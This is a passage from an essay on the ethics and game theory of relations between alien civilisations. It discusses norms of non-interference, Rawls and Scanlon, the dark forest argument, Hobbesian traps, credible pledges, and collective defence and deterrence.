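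His argument is strong against the claim to have discovered universal law, but much weaker against an advance commitment. A civilisation that binds itself needs only a rule for its own conduct, and such a rule is close to the human baseline that Bohlander recommends. Strangers must still be able to recognise the rule and benefit from it, which depends on how much it requires.

### Three strengths of norm

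The weakest norm worth having is a commitment not to attack. A stronger one rules out all interference, including friendly interference. Under a more generous norm, a civilisation gives weight to the other side's values when deciding how to use its own resources.

| Norm | What it costs | What one must know to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Not attacking | What others already hold, and the option of striking first | What is a civilisation, where it lives and what would injure it |
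| Not interfering | Trade, teaching and rescue, and any expansion that would disturb a neighbour | Who is there, before they notice anyone, and what would alter their course |
| Giving weight to the other's values | Some of one's own resources, or some freedom in how to use them | What the other values, what would satisfy it and whether it is telling the truth |

An expanding civilisation could break a norm against attacking others by destroying one it did not recognise as a civilisation. It might dim a star to collect energy, or dismantle a moon where something slow and unfamiliar lived. To keep the norm, it would have to survey each system before using it and leave alone anything it could not identify.

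Non-interference is best known from the Prime Directive in *Star Trek*. Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar exploration, quotes the directive's central idea, that each sentient species has a right to live "in accordance with its normal cultural evolution", and connects it with Haley's metalaw. *Metalaw and Interstellar Relations* (Freitas, 1977) points out that merely knowing an advanced civilisation exists could change a society's development, so strict non-interference requires total isolation. A civilisation that visibly alters whole regions of sky cannot comply, even if it stays far from inhabited planets. Strict non-interference also conflicts with Haley's rule, because following that rule requires learning what others want, which cannot be done without dealing with them.

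The norm of giving weight can require little of the stronger side. Suppose the stronger side holds nine tenths of all resources and the weaker side holds one tenth, and each side's utility is the square root of its resources, as in the insurance model. If the stronger side devotes 1 per cent of its holdings to what the weaker side values, its own utility falls by about 0.5 per cent and the weaker side's rises by about 4 per cent. Some wishes would take even less to satisfy. If a neighbour considers one nebula sacred, a civilisation with a billion other nebulae can leave it alone.

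If a civilisation gives more to beneficiaries who say they care more, they will all exaggerate how much they care. A fixed budget removes the incentive to exaggerate, because a beneficiary can then affect only how the civilisation spends the money, and does best by describing its wishes accurately.

These norms can conflict. If a civilisation asks its neighbours for medicine, they would provide it under the norm of giving weight but refuse under strict non-interference. Fasan's rules don't make help a legal duty. A commitment made in advance could do something similar, combining a firm duty not to attack, a presumption against interference that the other side can waive, and a small fixed budget for the other side's values. Even a small budget requires deciding which values deserve it.

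### Rawls and Scanlon on the reasonable

Roughly, values are reasonable if their holders are willing to live by terms that others could also accept. This leaves open what "could accept" means, since a frightened party will accept nearly any terms.

John Rawls addressed this with his criterion of reciprocity. Those who propose terms of cooperation must think it at least reasonable for others to accept those terms as free and equal parties, and not because they are dominated, manipulated or in a weak position. A stronger civilisation that offers its neighbour survival in exchange for servitude fails this test even if the neighbour agrees.

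Rawls (1999), in *The Law of Peoples*, asks how a liberal society should treat societies that are not liberal. He argues that nobody can know that such societies deserve sanctions before working out fair principles for relations between societies. He therefore rejects the inference that, because these societies deny their members freedom and equality, liberal societies should press them to change by economic or even military means.

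Rawls's own principles require toleration of what he calls "decent" peoples. A decent people has no aggressive aims and pursues its ends through diplomacy and trade. Its law protects basic human rights, including the rights to life, personal property and freedom from slavery. That law imposes real moral duties on everyone in the territory, and judges sincerely believe that it serves a common idea of justice. His example is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country. One religion may dominate its government, but people of other faiths are free to worship, and the authorities consult the groups people belong to.

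Rawls argues that denying respect to such a society would cause resentment and could slow the reforms liberals hope for. Audard reports that some critics think Rawls excuses too many violations of individual rights, while others, including John Gray, think he still imposes a liberal standard on the whole world.

Rawls also says that decent and liberal peoples would not consider utilitarianism for a law between peoples, because no people will count its own losses as outweighed by gains to others.

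T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers a test for individual conduct. An act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. To apply it, one asks what objection a person in each affected position would have to a proposed principle, then compares those objections with the objections to the alternatives. Only objections on behalf of individuals count, so a person cannot reject a principle merely because the universe would contain less beauty under it, and small benefits to a million people do not add up to outweigh one person's grave loss.

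The two tests can give different results for the same civilisation, because the parties in Rawls's international theory are whole peoples, while Scanlon considers each individual's objections. Rawls's list of human rights reduces this difference but doesn't eliminate it.

### Without a shared psychology

Both theories were written for humans. Rawls takes people "as they are", including their moral psychology, and assumes that members of a decent society can learn right from wrong. Scanlon relies on "generic reasons", the reasons that anyone in a certain position would typically have, such as wanting to avoid pain, rather than on what each actual person wants. Among humans these reasons are easy to guess, but nobody knows the generic reasons of a creature with no body, or of a colony that thinks as one.

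Freitas's *Xenology* suggests that intelligent but solitary animals, such as sentient octopuses, might have no notion of truth or reciprocity because they never had to live with their own kind. Korbitz (2010) makes a similar point about machines in *The limits of Metalaw and the need for further elaboration*. He thinks the first intelligence humans encounter is increasingly likely to be artificial, and it might not be sentient, free or mortal. Fasan's rule about suicide, for example, means little to a machine that can restore itself from a copy.

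*Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism* takes the opposite view, arguing that ethics can transcend its biological origins much as science does, and that the Golden Rule may be as universally true as the theory of relativity. But unlike a disagreement about relativity, a disagreement about promises could not be settled by an experiment that both civilisations accept.

Part of each test still applies. Almost any agent with aims must exist and control some resources to pursue them, so it has a reason to object to being destroyed or losing all its resources, whether or not it can feel pain. Rawls's requirement of peaceful external conduct also still applies, since outsiders can observe whether a civilisation attacks its neighbours even if they don't understand its inner life. His human rights requirement is harder to apply, because one must know which beings in another society have interests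 and what those interests are.

This suggests a thin test, under which a civilisation counts as reasonable if it can recognise that others have aims and keeps to boundaries that leave them room to pursue those aims. Sentient octopuses could pass it without any sense of fairness, but they might keep to the boundaries only because crossing them is dangerous. Rawls calls such an arrangement a *modus vivendi*, which lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it. A civilisation can therefore use the thin test to decide whom to leave alone today, but passing it is poor evidence of how the other side will behave once it is stronger.

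### Values that require others to suffer

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) to illustrate points about metaethics, the study of what moral claims are. In its first part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human ship meets a crystalline species whose parents may have a hundred children each and eat nearly all of them. The children can think and talk, and they protest as the adults eat them. The custom began as a way to prevent starvation, and the species severely punished parents who spared their own children. It built its whole morality on the custom, and its word for "good" means "to eat children". It could now prevent the extra births but chooses not to, because it regards the sacrifice as the central truth of life.

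The Babyeaters, as the crew call them, are otherwise good neighbours. They show trust from the start by leaving their ship undefended and sending an enormous archive of their culture. They have had no wars among themselves since they finished adopting the scientific method. They may well count as reasonable on the thin test, though some of their stories describe aliens who spare their children as monsters that should be exterminated. They fail Rawls's test because their law does not protect the right to life. They fail Scanlon's test even more clearly, because a child about to be eaten has a stronger objection than any parent deprived of a ritual.

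A norm of giving weight to reasonable values should clearly not support more baby-eating. It could still support whatever else the Babyeaters care about, such as their art. Whether to stop them by force is a much harder question. Persuasion looks hopeless in the story and might do harm. The crew's expert on alien minds thinks that if the Babyeaters became convinced they had done wrong, they would exterminate themselves, because they have no concept of forgiveness.

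Then a third and far more powerful species appears, the Superhappies, who have abolished their own suffering. They are horrified that humans let their children feel pain. They intend to alter the Babyeaters so that the children they eat are never conscious, remove pain from human life, and adopt some human and Babyeater values. In one ending humanity submits, and in the other the crew blow up the sun of an inhabited human system to cut the Superhappies off from the rest of humanity.

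A clause that permits intervention against terrible practices would allow humans to act against the Babyeaters, and Superhappies to act against humans. A civilisation drafting the clause in advance does not know whether it will use the clause or have it used against it. One response is to drop the clause and accept that atrocities in other civilisations will continue. A narrower clause would permit intervention only on behalf of victims who object, and only to the extent needed to protect them. That would cover the Babyeaters' children. It would not cover most human children, who may dislike pain but would be unlikely to ask aliens to redesign their species. Some might, though, and outsiders would have to judge which objections are genuine. Even so, the narrower clause is easier to defend to the civilisations it might be used against.

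### Values that demand everything

A civilisation may want every star in reach and still be reasonable. The linear agents of the insurance model always want more, but they can settle for a share and keep to it. Rawls and Scanlon both judge a party by the terms it is willing to live by, not by how much it wants. A civilisation is unreasonable if it accepts no boundary, perhaps because its religion treats every unconverted star as an abomination. Under a norm, others can spare such a civilisation as long as it remains contained, but they cannot sensibly give weight to its central aim. Whether they should also punish it is a matter for conditional commitments.

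Selfless values can be just as demanding. *Universalist ethics in extraterrestrial encounter* (Baum, 2010) examines civilisations that value something equally whether it occurs in themselves or in others. The outcome when two such civilisations meet depends on whether they value the same things, need the same resources, are equally efficient at producing what they value, and can destroy each other. They may cooperate, ignore each other or go to war. One may also sacrifice itself for the other, or both may race to be the first to commit suicide.

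In *The Ethics of Outer Space*, Baum (2016) explains how such a race could arise. Suppose humans care only about happy experience and find that the aliens are much better at having it, while the aliens care only about flourishing ecosystems and find that humans are better at maintaining them. Each side would then want to make room for the other. Baum concedes that this may sound absurd but describes it as a case of sacrifice for the greater good.

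A small model shows what is wrong with the race. Suppose each civilisation, if it had all the resources, would produce one unit of what it values and three units of what the other values. If both survive, they share the resources equally. The first figure in each cell is the amount of happiness, which the humans want, and the second is the amount of flourishing ecosystem, which the aliens want.

| | Aliens survive | Aliens destroy themselves |
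|---|---|---|
| **Humans survive** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Humans destroy themselves** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each side does best if it dies while the other lives. If they are many light years apart, they may not learn of each other's decisions in time. In the symmetric equilibrium of this game, each destroys itself with probability one half, so both die in one case out of four. Each then expects 1.5 units of what it values, compared with 2 if both stay alive. Both would benefit from an advance norm against sacrificing themselves without the other side's agreement. The norm would need enforcing, since each side could gain by breaking it.

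Baum's analysis also shows that impartial values do not guarantee safety. An impartial civilisation might destroy humanity to make room for beings with better lives, whereas a selfish one might leave us alone or enjoy watching us. The impartial civilisation may be consistent, and willing to make way in turn for something more efficient than itself. Everybody could follow the principle that the less efficient should yield, so it arguably passes the Kantian test on which Fasan relied. Consistency is therefore too weak a standard for the norm. The principle fails Rawls's test, because a people cannot reasonably be expected to accept its own destruction for someone else's gain, and Scanlon's, because those who die have a far stronger complaint than those who are never created.

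Not everyone will accept that verdict. Baum favours valuing experience equally across species, and a convinced utilitarian may reply that Rawls and Scanlon merely let existing parties veto a better universe. A utilitarian civilisation could still have a reason to adopt the norm, because it may be wrong about which lives are better and an extermination cannot be undone.

### Civilisations too young to have a say

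A young civilisation cannot sign a treaty or return a favour, so Gauthier's bargainers would owe it nothing. But Scanlon's approach allows for trustees, who ask what a being could reasonably reject if it could take part. A trustee for the people of the Stone Age would surely reject a principle that let the first visitor take the planet.

Human lawyers have sometimes proposed less considerate rules. In 1963 Myres McDougal, Harold Lasswell and Ivan Vlasic recommended actively colonising worlds thinly populated by people of "inferior culture", arguing that inhabitants who did not know how to exploit their resources had lost their opportunity. Freitas's collection also contains much more protective proposals. In 1962 E. Conrad Miller suggested that nobody should contact a planet until its inhabitants had achieved spaceflight, and that visitors should hand over nothing beyond both sides' technical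 competence. In 1974 the writer Sylvia Engdahl argued that colonists must leave a young species its whole solar system, because it will need the room later.

Spaceflight is a convenient threshold because outsiders can see it, but it is a poor guide to whether a society can cope with contact. It also offers no protection to a species that lives under an ice sheet and may never build a rocket. Life that has not yet produced a civilisation might do so one day. *Cutting the Ethical Pie for Engaging ETI* cites a principle from Margaret Race and Richard Randolph that explorers should not substantively or irreparably alter an extraterrestrial ecosystem, even one without intelligent life. Following this principle on every planet with microbes could become expensive.

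An expanding civilisation would give up very little by reserving room for civilisations that already exist. A reserve covering everything within 100 light years of the Sun would contain about 10,000 stars, or roughly a ten-millionth of those in the Milky Way. If young civilisations are rare, an expanding civilisation could leave each one an entire galaxy, which is one twenty-billionth of what Ord says we can still affect. The larger reserve is better insurance, because a civilisation confined to a tiny bubble by the time it matures has lost most of its future, even if no one has attacked it.

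Isolation requires little of an advanced civilisation, but it can be cruel. Strict non-interference would mean letting an asteroid destroy a young civilisation. The anthropologist Magoroh Maruyama, whom Freitas quotes, attacked the assumption that a culture is perfect because it took thousands of years to develop. Cultures change even without interference. The historian William McNeill thought that contact might have no drastic effects if humans could accept or reject what it offered, but that forced contact could end human civilisation as they knew it.

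On that view, the norm should protect the young civilisation's ability to refuse. It could allow a visitor to deflect the asteroid unseen and to answer if the inhabitants call, but forbid it to land uninvited or make any offer they could not turn down. The visitor would still be taking a risk, because it cannot know whether the civilisation it protects will later try to conquer others.

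## Fear, third parties and the survival of peace at first contact

A civilisation that spares a weaker neighbour risks being attacked if that neighbour grows strong. Some writers conclude that it should strike while it still can. If they are right, few civilisations would keep a norm against attacking, however sincerely they adopted it.

### The dark forest

Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) gave this argument its name by likening the universe to a forest of armed hunters who keep quiet and shoot whatever they notice. A character in the novel takes as axioms that survival is a civilisation's first need and that civilisations keep expanding while the amount of matter stays the same. The argument depends mainly on two further ideas. The "chain of suspicion" means that neither side can be sure of the other's intentions, or of what the other believes about its own. A "technological explosion"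 could let a backward civilisation overtake its observers within a few centuries, so they cannot rely on its present weakness.

Physics gives some support to the fear of sudden attack. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, calculates that a tonne of matter moving at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the yield of all the world's nuclear weapons. A telescope as sensitive as Hubble might detect a large probe approaching at 12 per cent of the speed of light only 12 to 24 hours before impact. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers a vessel so fast that less than an hour passes on board while a year passes for an outside observer. After travelling for that year, it would arrive only 0.15 seconds after the light from its departure. The paper argues that civilisations living at such speeds would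 be so exposed to attack that they would have strong motives to hide, or to send out probes to destroy potential rivals first.

### Attacking out of fear

An attack of this kind can happen without malice or greed. In a Hobbesian trap, each side attacks only because it fears that the other will attack first. The table models two civilisations that have noticed each other and must each choose peace or attack without knowing the other's choice. It shows the payoffs to one civilisation, and the game is symmetric.

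| | The other keeps the peace | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the peace** | 4 | 0 |
| **Attack** | 3 | 2 |

The two civilisations each do best if both keep the peace, and neither has any reason to attack a civilisation it knows to be peaceful. But if p is the chance that the other side is peaceful, keeping the peace is worth 4p and attacking is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Peace is the better choice only when p is above two thirds.

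Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, mutual peace and mutual attack, and each confirms the expectations that lead to it. Mutual attack is the "risk-dominant" outcome because attacking is the better choice against a stranger who seems equally likely to attack or keep the peace, with an expected value of 2.5, compared with 2 for peace.

Peace is harder to keep when each side fears that the other will attack out of fear. A civilisation that sees a 20 per cent chance that a stranger is hostile by nature would still keep the peace. But if it also sees a 20 per cent chance that a stranger with no hostile aims would attack out of fear, the chance that the stranger will be peaceful falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. This is below the two thirds needed for the civilisation to keep the peace, so it attacks. The stranger can reason in the same way and attack too,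 which would justify each side's fear.

Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, modelled civilisations that reason about each other's reasoning. In their model, a strong civilisation may attack pre-emptively if it expects another to surpass it and is unsure of the other's intentions. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, points out that in this model attacks and observations arrive instantly at any distance and every civilisation knows where all the others are, neither of which would be true for real civilisations.

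Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign strong enough to punish anyone who attacks. No ruler could do this across a galaxy, where news of a crime may take thousands of years to arrive. Peace then depends on what each side believes about the other and on what third parties might do to an attacker.

### What a pledge can change

In the insurance model, each civilisation did better by staying out of the norm whatever the other did. Here, a civilisation that trusts the other side already wants to keep the peace, so a pledge only has to overcome fear. But if striking a peaceful party had a payoff of 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone would not be enough to keep the peace.

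Take a civilisation that puts the chance of a peaceful stranger at 60 per cent and is therefore about to attack. It then learns that the stranger pledged long ago never to strike first. Assume that all peaceful civilisations make this pledge and that a fraction s of aggressive ones make it too. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the stranger is peaceful becomes

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4s)

which is above two thirds whenever s is below three quarters. Even a pledge that half of all aggressors would fake raises the figure to 75 per cent and keeps the peace. If all of them would fake it, the figure stays at 60 per cent and the attack goes ahead.

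Aggressors have good reason to fake a pledge of peace, because an attacker gets a payoff of 3 if its victim is peaceful but only 2 if the victim also attacks. If the pledge requires no sacrifice, every aggressor will make it, and the stranger will learn nothing from it. A pledge helps only if it is harder for an aggressor to make than for a peaceful civilisation, and it has to be more reliable where suspicion is greater. If the stranger initially sees a 10 per cent chance that the other side is peaceful, the pledge would work only if fewer than one aggressor in 18 could fake it.

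A sincere commitment to peace is dangerous if the other side doesn't believe it. Suppose both sides would attack without such a commitment, and each would get a payoff of 2. A civilisation that commits to peace gets 4 if the other side believes it and 0 if not, so committing is worthwhile only if it thinks the chance of being believed is more than half.

### Whether strangers could understand a pledge

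Another civilisation has to understand a pledge before it can believe it, and Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, doubt that it could. Their argument rests on what the philosopher W. V. Quine called radical translation, which means learning a wholly unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A linguist can do this by living among the speakers, trying out words and watching how people react. According to the view of language that Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis call the most influential, this is the only way, because words get their meaning from how people use them in context. A message from another star arrives without that context, and each reply takes years or centuries.

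Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that exchanging signals cannot by itself produce meaningful communication. Unable to reassure each other, both sides may fall into the Hobbesian trap and destroy each other. They therefore consider contact an underestimated existential risk, and the location of another civilisation an information hazard, meaning true information that is dangerous to spread. They use a game taken from the Cold War, in which war is the risk-dominant outcome. But Dam notes that they also say it "might be premature" to conclude that humanity ought to strike first.

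The argument is strongest for short-lived societies that want quick answers. A civilisation that lasts a million years could complete 10,000 exchanges with a neighbour 50 light years away, which leaves much more room for trial and error. A probe in the neighbour's system could exchange messages within minutes, although its arrival might cause the alarm it was meant to prevent.

Peace in this game also does not require translation, because each side needs only to raise its estimate that the other is peaceful, and conduct can do that. If a civilisation could have destroyed its neighbours at any time in the past hundred thousand years and has not, they already have evidence that it is peaceful. Conduct conveys detailed norms poorly, though. A stranger might infer from it that a civilisation does not strike first, but could hardly infer that it gives weight to reasonable values, or what it means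 by "reasonable".

### A crowd of unseen neighbours

In a later paper, *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) argue that there may be a way out of the trap. They start from what a civilisation would learn by finding another one nearby. If the nearest civilisation were 50 light years away, it would be one among roughly 1,250 stars. At that density, the Milky Way would hold about 80 million civilisations. A single case is weak evidence for that number, but it does suggest that many more civilisations exist than the two that have met.

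If a large share of civilisations attacked whatever they noticed, the neighbour would probably not have survived, and neither would the civilisation observing it. Jebari and Asker infer that some mechanism, which need not be identified, may be preventing attacks. Both sides can make this inference, and if each therefore assumes that the other is unlikely to attack, they avoid the trap of striking first out of fear.

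How much this proves depends on how long the neighbour has been visible. The Earth has leaked radio signals for about a century, so a civilisation 200 light years away has not yet received them, and a strike from there could not arrive until at least 400 years after the first broadcast. Our survival so far is therefore almost no evidence of whether it would attack. The survival of a neighbour that had been conspicuous for a million years would be far better evidence, because everyone in the galaxy would have had time to notice and respond.

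Attacks might be rare only because nearly everyone hides. In that case, the dark forest argument is correct, and a conspicuous neighbour has survived only because nobody has reached it yet. Jebari and Asker's argument works much better if potential attackers hold back because they fear what others would do to them.

### Survivors and witnesses

Korhonen argues that this fear would be reasonable. A civilisation so advanced that nobody can harm it gains no security by destroying others. A vulnerable one has a motive to strike first, but it must also fear retaliation if the strike fails. Cold War planners faced the same choice. In 1954 a study group briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to bring about war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the United States. The plan was rejected, partly because some Soviet bombs would have got through.

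An interstellar attacker would know much less about its target than those planners did. If a million civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart on average. The attacker's information would be 200 years old when it launched and at least 400 years old when the weapon arrived. By then, the target might have colonies or better weapons. It might also have been a decoy from the start, since an advanced civilisation could imitate a primitive one to lure aggressors into the open. Korhonen compares a would-be attacker to a sixteenth-century captain who sees yachts off a modern resort and assumes his galleon is a match for the locals.

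An attack that leaves survivors creates the enemy it was meant to prevent. At 1 per cent annual growth, five thousand survivors could become seven billion people in about 1,400 years. Korhonen gives a figure of little more than 700 years, but that would require 2 per cent growth. Either period is very short compared with the age of the galaxy.

Witnesses make attacking more dangerous. *Why Hobbes' State of Nature Is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* cites a similar point, that among individuals without a government, whoever attacks first marks herself as especially dangerous and gives others reason to eliminate her first. Korhonen thinks the most likely witnesses are colonies of the victim's species or the attacker's own. Even colonies of the attacker's species would worry, because they compete with the attacker for the same habitats and might suffer in any retaliation.

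Korhonen combines these points in one equation. The attacker escapes punishment only if it has identified every important target, hit them all hard enough, permanently destroyed the victim's ability to retaliate, and has no witness able and willing to act:

P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no such witness)

An attacker that is 95 per cent sure of each factor has an 18.5 per cent chance of being punished, and one that is 90 per cent sure has a 34 per cent chance.

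Such odds would change the game of fear considerably. Suppose that any attack, whatever the other side does, brings ruin with probability r and reduces the attacker's payoff to 0. Attacking is then worth (1 − r)(2 + p), and peace is the better choice when

p > 2(1 − r) / (3 + r)

With r at 18.5 per cent, the required confidence in the stranger falls from 67 to 51 per cent. Once r exceeds 20 per cent, the required confidence drops below 50 per cent, and mutual peace becomes the risk-dominant outcome. But three of Korhonen's four factors concern the victim, and if the only danger to an attacker is a 5 per cent chance that a witness acts, the required confidence is still 62 per cent.

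The probabilities are illustrative, and Korhonen leaves readers to judge whether an attacker could be so confident. The argument also depends on someone being able to identify the attacker. An aggressor might launch from an uninhabited system or frame a rival, and fear of punishment would then restrain it less.

### Deciding with an incomplete list of neighbours

In 2026 Harvey Dam, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, proved how far unseen parties can upset any conclusion drawn from only the two civilisations that have met. Dam examined sixteen earlier treatments of whether to strike first and found that ten assume a known set of players. But no civilisation can be certain that it has noticed everyone nearby, a situation Dam calls an "open roster".

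In the model, a civilisation wants to survive for as many time steps as possible. It has located one neighbour and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. Parties it has not noticed may attack it, help it or destroy the neighbour, and what they do may depend on its choice.

Dam's main example is the most favourable case for striking, a neighbour known to attack at every step after the first. The civilisation has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a step without an attack. An attack by the neighbour destroys it 99 per cent of the time, and its own strike destroys the neighbour 90 per cent of the time. Over a first step and two later ones, it is alive at the start of 2.63 steps on average if it strikes and 1.91 if it does not. With nobody else around, striking therefore gains it 0.72 of a step.

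Unseen parties could reverse this. They might destroy the neighbour at once whatever the civilisation does, then protect the civilisation if it held back and attack it if it struck. Striking would then leave it up to 0.9 of a step worse off. If w is the chance that unseen parties act at all, striking is sure to be the better choice only if (1 − w) × 0.72 is at least w × 0.9, so w can be at most 0.445.

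Over longer periods, the possible loss from striking grows much faster than the gain. With two hundred later steps, a civilisation that strikes gains about 7 steps if nobody else acts and could lose about 179 if somebody does. The limit on w falls to 0.039. As the table shows, this fall depends on helpers who can make survival nearly certain.

| Later steps | Highest chance of unseen parties acting at which striking is better under every belief | The same, if unseen parties never help |
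|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

If the civilisation could be sure that unseen parties were far enough away that any reply from them would take five steps to reach it, the limit over six later steps would rise from 0.398 to 0.768. Dam's general result, which assumes no such delay, puts the limit below one half for every course of action, including collaboration and doing neither, unless the civilisation knows that every alternative would destroy it.

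Above the limit, the theorem shows only that some belief with the same chance of outside action favours a course other than striking first. Striking first may still be the best choice on many reasonable beliefs, so the theorem does not prove it wrong. The theorem limits the case for peace in the same way, and Dam writes that the results "recommend no course".

In one of Dam's examples, third parties make attacking the safer choice. A strong enemy and a weak one are both looking for targets, and the weak one notices the civilisation only if the civilisation strikes its neighbour. The strong enemy can attack only once, so if the weak enemy is likely to reach the civilisation first, the strong one may do better to attack elsewhere. With Dam's numbers, the civilisation can expect to be alive at the start of 4.87 of the seven steps if it strikes, but only 1.97 if it does nothing. This result depends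 on a very particular arrangement of enemies, but it shows that the presence of witnesses does not automatically favour peaceful civilisations.

The theorem leaves open how unseen civilisations behave, and a widely held norm would affect that behaviour. A civilisation with good reason to think that most others help those who show restraint and oppose those who strike first could rule out many of the beliefs that make attacking look like the best choice.

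### One galactic club or many cliques

A norm can restrain attackers in this way only if enough civilisations share it. The zoo hypothesis, the idea that other civilisations have agreed to leave the Earth alone, raises the same question of whether they could all keep to a norm, since a single dissenter could break the agreement with one message. In *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, Forgan (2016) simulated how many separate groups the civilisations of one galaxy would form.

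The simulation scatters civilisations through a ring of the Milky Way between about 20,000 and 33,000 light years from the centre, and gives each a random date of appearance and a random lifespan. The earliest civilisation leads the first group. A later civilisation joins if a signal from the leader could have reached its home before it arose, and if their lifespans allow the two to communicate. Forgan assumes that each new member then develops under the leader's norms. The earliest civilisation left out starts a second group, and so on until every civilisation belongs to a group. Forgan ran the simulation 30 times for each combination of settings.

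Many groups usually formed. When civilisations lasted 100,000 years on average and their dates of appearance had a standard deviation of 100 million years, each was alone unless there were more than 300. When the standard deviation was only a million years and there were more than 1,000 civilisations, the number of groups fell to about three. In runs with 500 civilisations, a single group formed only when the average lifespan exceeded about 250,000 years. One very old civilisation was not enough to unite the rest. Forgan's overall conclusion is stricter. For a single group to form, all civilisations would have to last much longer than a million years and appear close together in time.

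The size of the galaxy explains much of this. Opposite edges of the ring are about 65,000 light years apart, so a signal could be in transit for most of a short-lived civilisation's history. The simulation may overstate the prospects for a club, because a young civilisation that hears from older ones need not adopt their norms, though it may also understate them, because separate groups can later meet and agree on terms. Forgan expects such groups to hold very different views about the rights and duties of thinking beings.

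These results are a problem for any norm that civilisations must learn from the same source, but less so for a norm they can reach on their own. Groups that have never been in contact are unlikely to have written the same eleven rules of metalaw, but they might all have decided not to strike first. Punishment doesn't require a galaxy-wide club either, because a would-be attacker has reason to hold back if the only group within reach of it would respond.

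### Whether collective defence favours the peaceful

Korhonen suggests that aggressors may die out over time if peaceful civilisations defend one another. In the simulations of international relations that Korhonen cites, vigilant groups of peaceful states outlast aggressive ones even when retaliation comes late. Allies many light years away could seldom stop a surprise attack, but they could punish it.

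Borisenko (2026), in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, makes collective defence the main reason to expect friendly neighbours. A planet that sends out settlers loses control of them almost at once, and in time their descendants will be better adapted to space than the people who stayed behind. Because the home planet could not win a war against them, its safety would depend on a cooperative culture, which it would want to establish before the first ship left. Borisenko adds that the members of such a culture need no standing arsenals, because interstellar journeys take so long that they can build weapons after an aggressor has revealed itself.

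The point about settlers is good. It closely resembles the insurance argument, except that here the home planet can predict that it will be the weaker side. The claim that cooperation has spread across the galaxy is much less well supported. Borisenko treats Korhonen as having shown the advantage of collective defence, but Korhonen offers only an analogy with human states and an equation with assumed probabilities.

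Punishment is also a service that everyone would like someone else to provide. Suppose each witness gains v if somebody stops the aggressor and pays c if it does the job itself. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. If n witnesses decide separately and all follow the same strategy, the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (c/v)^(n/(n − 1))

If c is half of v, the chance that at least one witness punishes is 75 per cent with two witnesses, and it falls towards 50 per cent as their number grows, unless they have agreed beforehand who will act. The same reluctance would weaken the dark forest, since each hunter would rather let another take the risk of shooting.

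Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, reaches a similarly hopeful conclusion without relying on collective defence. Vallstrom imagines hunters who have lucky and unlucky days. A hunter who shares a large catch gives up meat she could hardly use, and she survives a later run of bad luck because the hunter she fed is still alive to feed her. Vallstrom argues that evolution therefore favours cooperation in machines and societies as well as animals, most strongly when extra resources bring little benefit.

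Vallstrom defines diminishing returns strictly, as value that grows more slowly than any root of the quantity. Logarithmic values meet this definition, but the square-root values used in the insurance model do not. For a civilisation that owns 100 billion stars, doubling its territory increases the total value by less than 3 per cent if its values are logarithmic, compared with 41 per cent under square-root values. If most civilisations have logarithmic values, few will think conquest worthwhile.

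Both evolutionary arguments depend on repeated encounters over time. Hunters meet every day, and one who refuses to share soon suffers for it. Expanding civilisations may meet only a few others in their entire history, and Hanson and colleagues estimate that hundreds of millions of years pass between meetings. Selection has little effect over so few encounters, and a victim that dies in the first one cannot retaliate or return a favour. The arguments are more convincing for the crowded galaxy that Borisenko imagines, or for many settlements of a single species.

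### Offence, defence and scorched earth

How much a civilisation has to fear also depends on whether attacking is easier than defending. In *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, a talk on conflict at the scale of galaxies, Anders Sandberg lists several things that could stop wars in space: flat borders between sides with nearly equal technology, an advantage for defenders, and scorched-earth strategies, in which a defender ruins its own territory so an invader gains nothing by taking it.

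A scorched-earth threat gives a defender bargaining power even if it is sure to lose a war. Suppose the weaker side holds 10 per cent of all resources and can destroy half of its holdings before it loses them, and the stronger side would use up 2 per cent of all resources in conquering it. The stronger side would then gain a net 3 per cent from conquest and should accept any settlement that gives it more, so the weaker side can hope to keep nearly 7 of its 10 per cent. If the weaker side could destroy more than 80 per cent of its holdings, the stronger side would lose by conquest, and the weaker side could keep everything without any norm.

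This threat is hard to make convincing. Once the invasion is under way, the defender gains nothing by burning the territory, and it might prefer to leave its libraries and forests to the invader. It would have to prepare the destruction in advance, perhaps by automatic means, and an accident could then ruin the territory in peacetime. The threat also does not deter an enemy that wants its neighbour dead and has no interest in its resources.

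That last case matters because destroying a civilisation is different from conquering it. A fast projectile can wreck a planet, so attackers have the advantage over societies that live on one or two worlds. But to take and hold a star system, an invader must bring its forces across light years and fight a defender who has the whole system's resources. The Hobbesian trap is therefore most dangerous for young, planet-bound civilisations, and should ease as they spread out.

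Spreading out also weakens deterrence. Sandberg holds that mutually assured destruction does not work at large enough scales. Korhonen suggests that the threat of losing between 1 and 10 per cent of everything would deter an advanced civilisation. A single projectile could do that much damage to a society on one planet, but a civilisation with a billion star systems would have to lose at least ten million. The threat of retaliation may therefore protect young civilisations from each other but not from a very large one. A weak neighbour of such a civilisation has to rely on the defender's advantage, scorched earth, or a norm that the large civilisation adopted before it grew.

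### Civilisations that only expand

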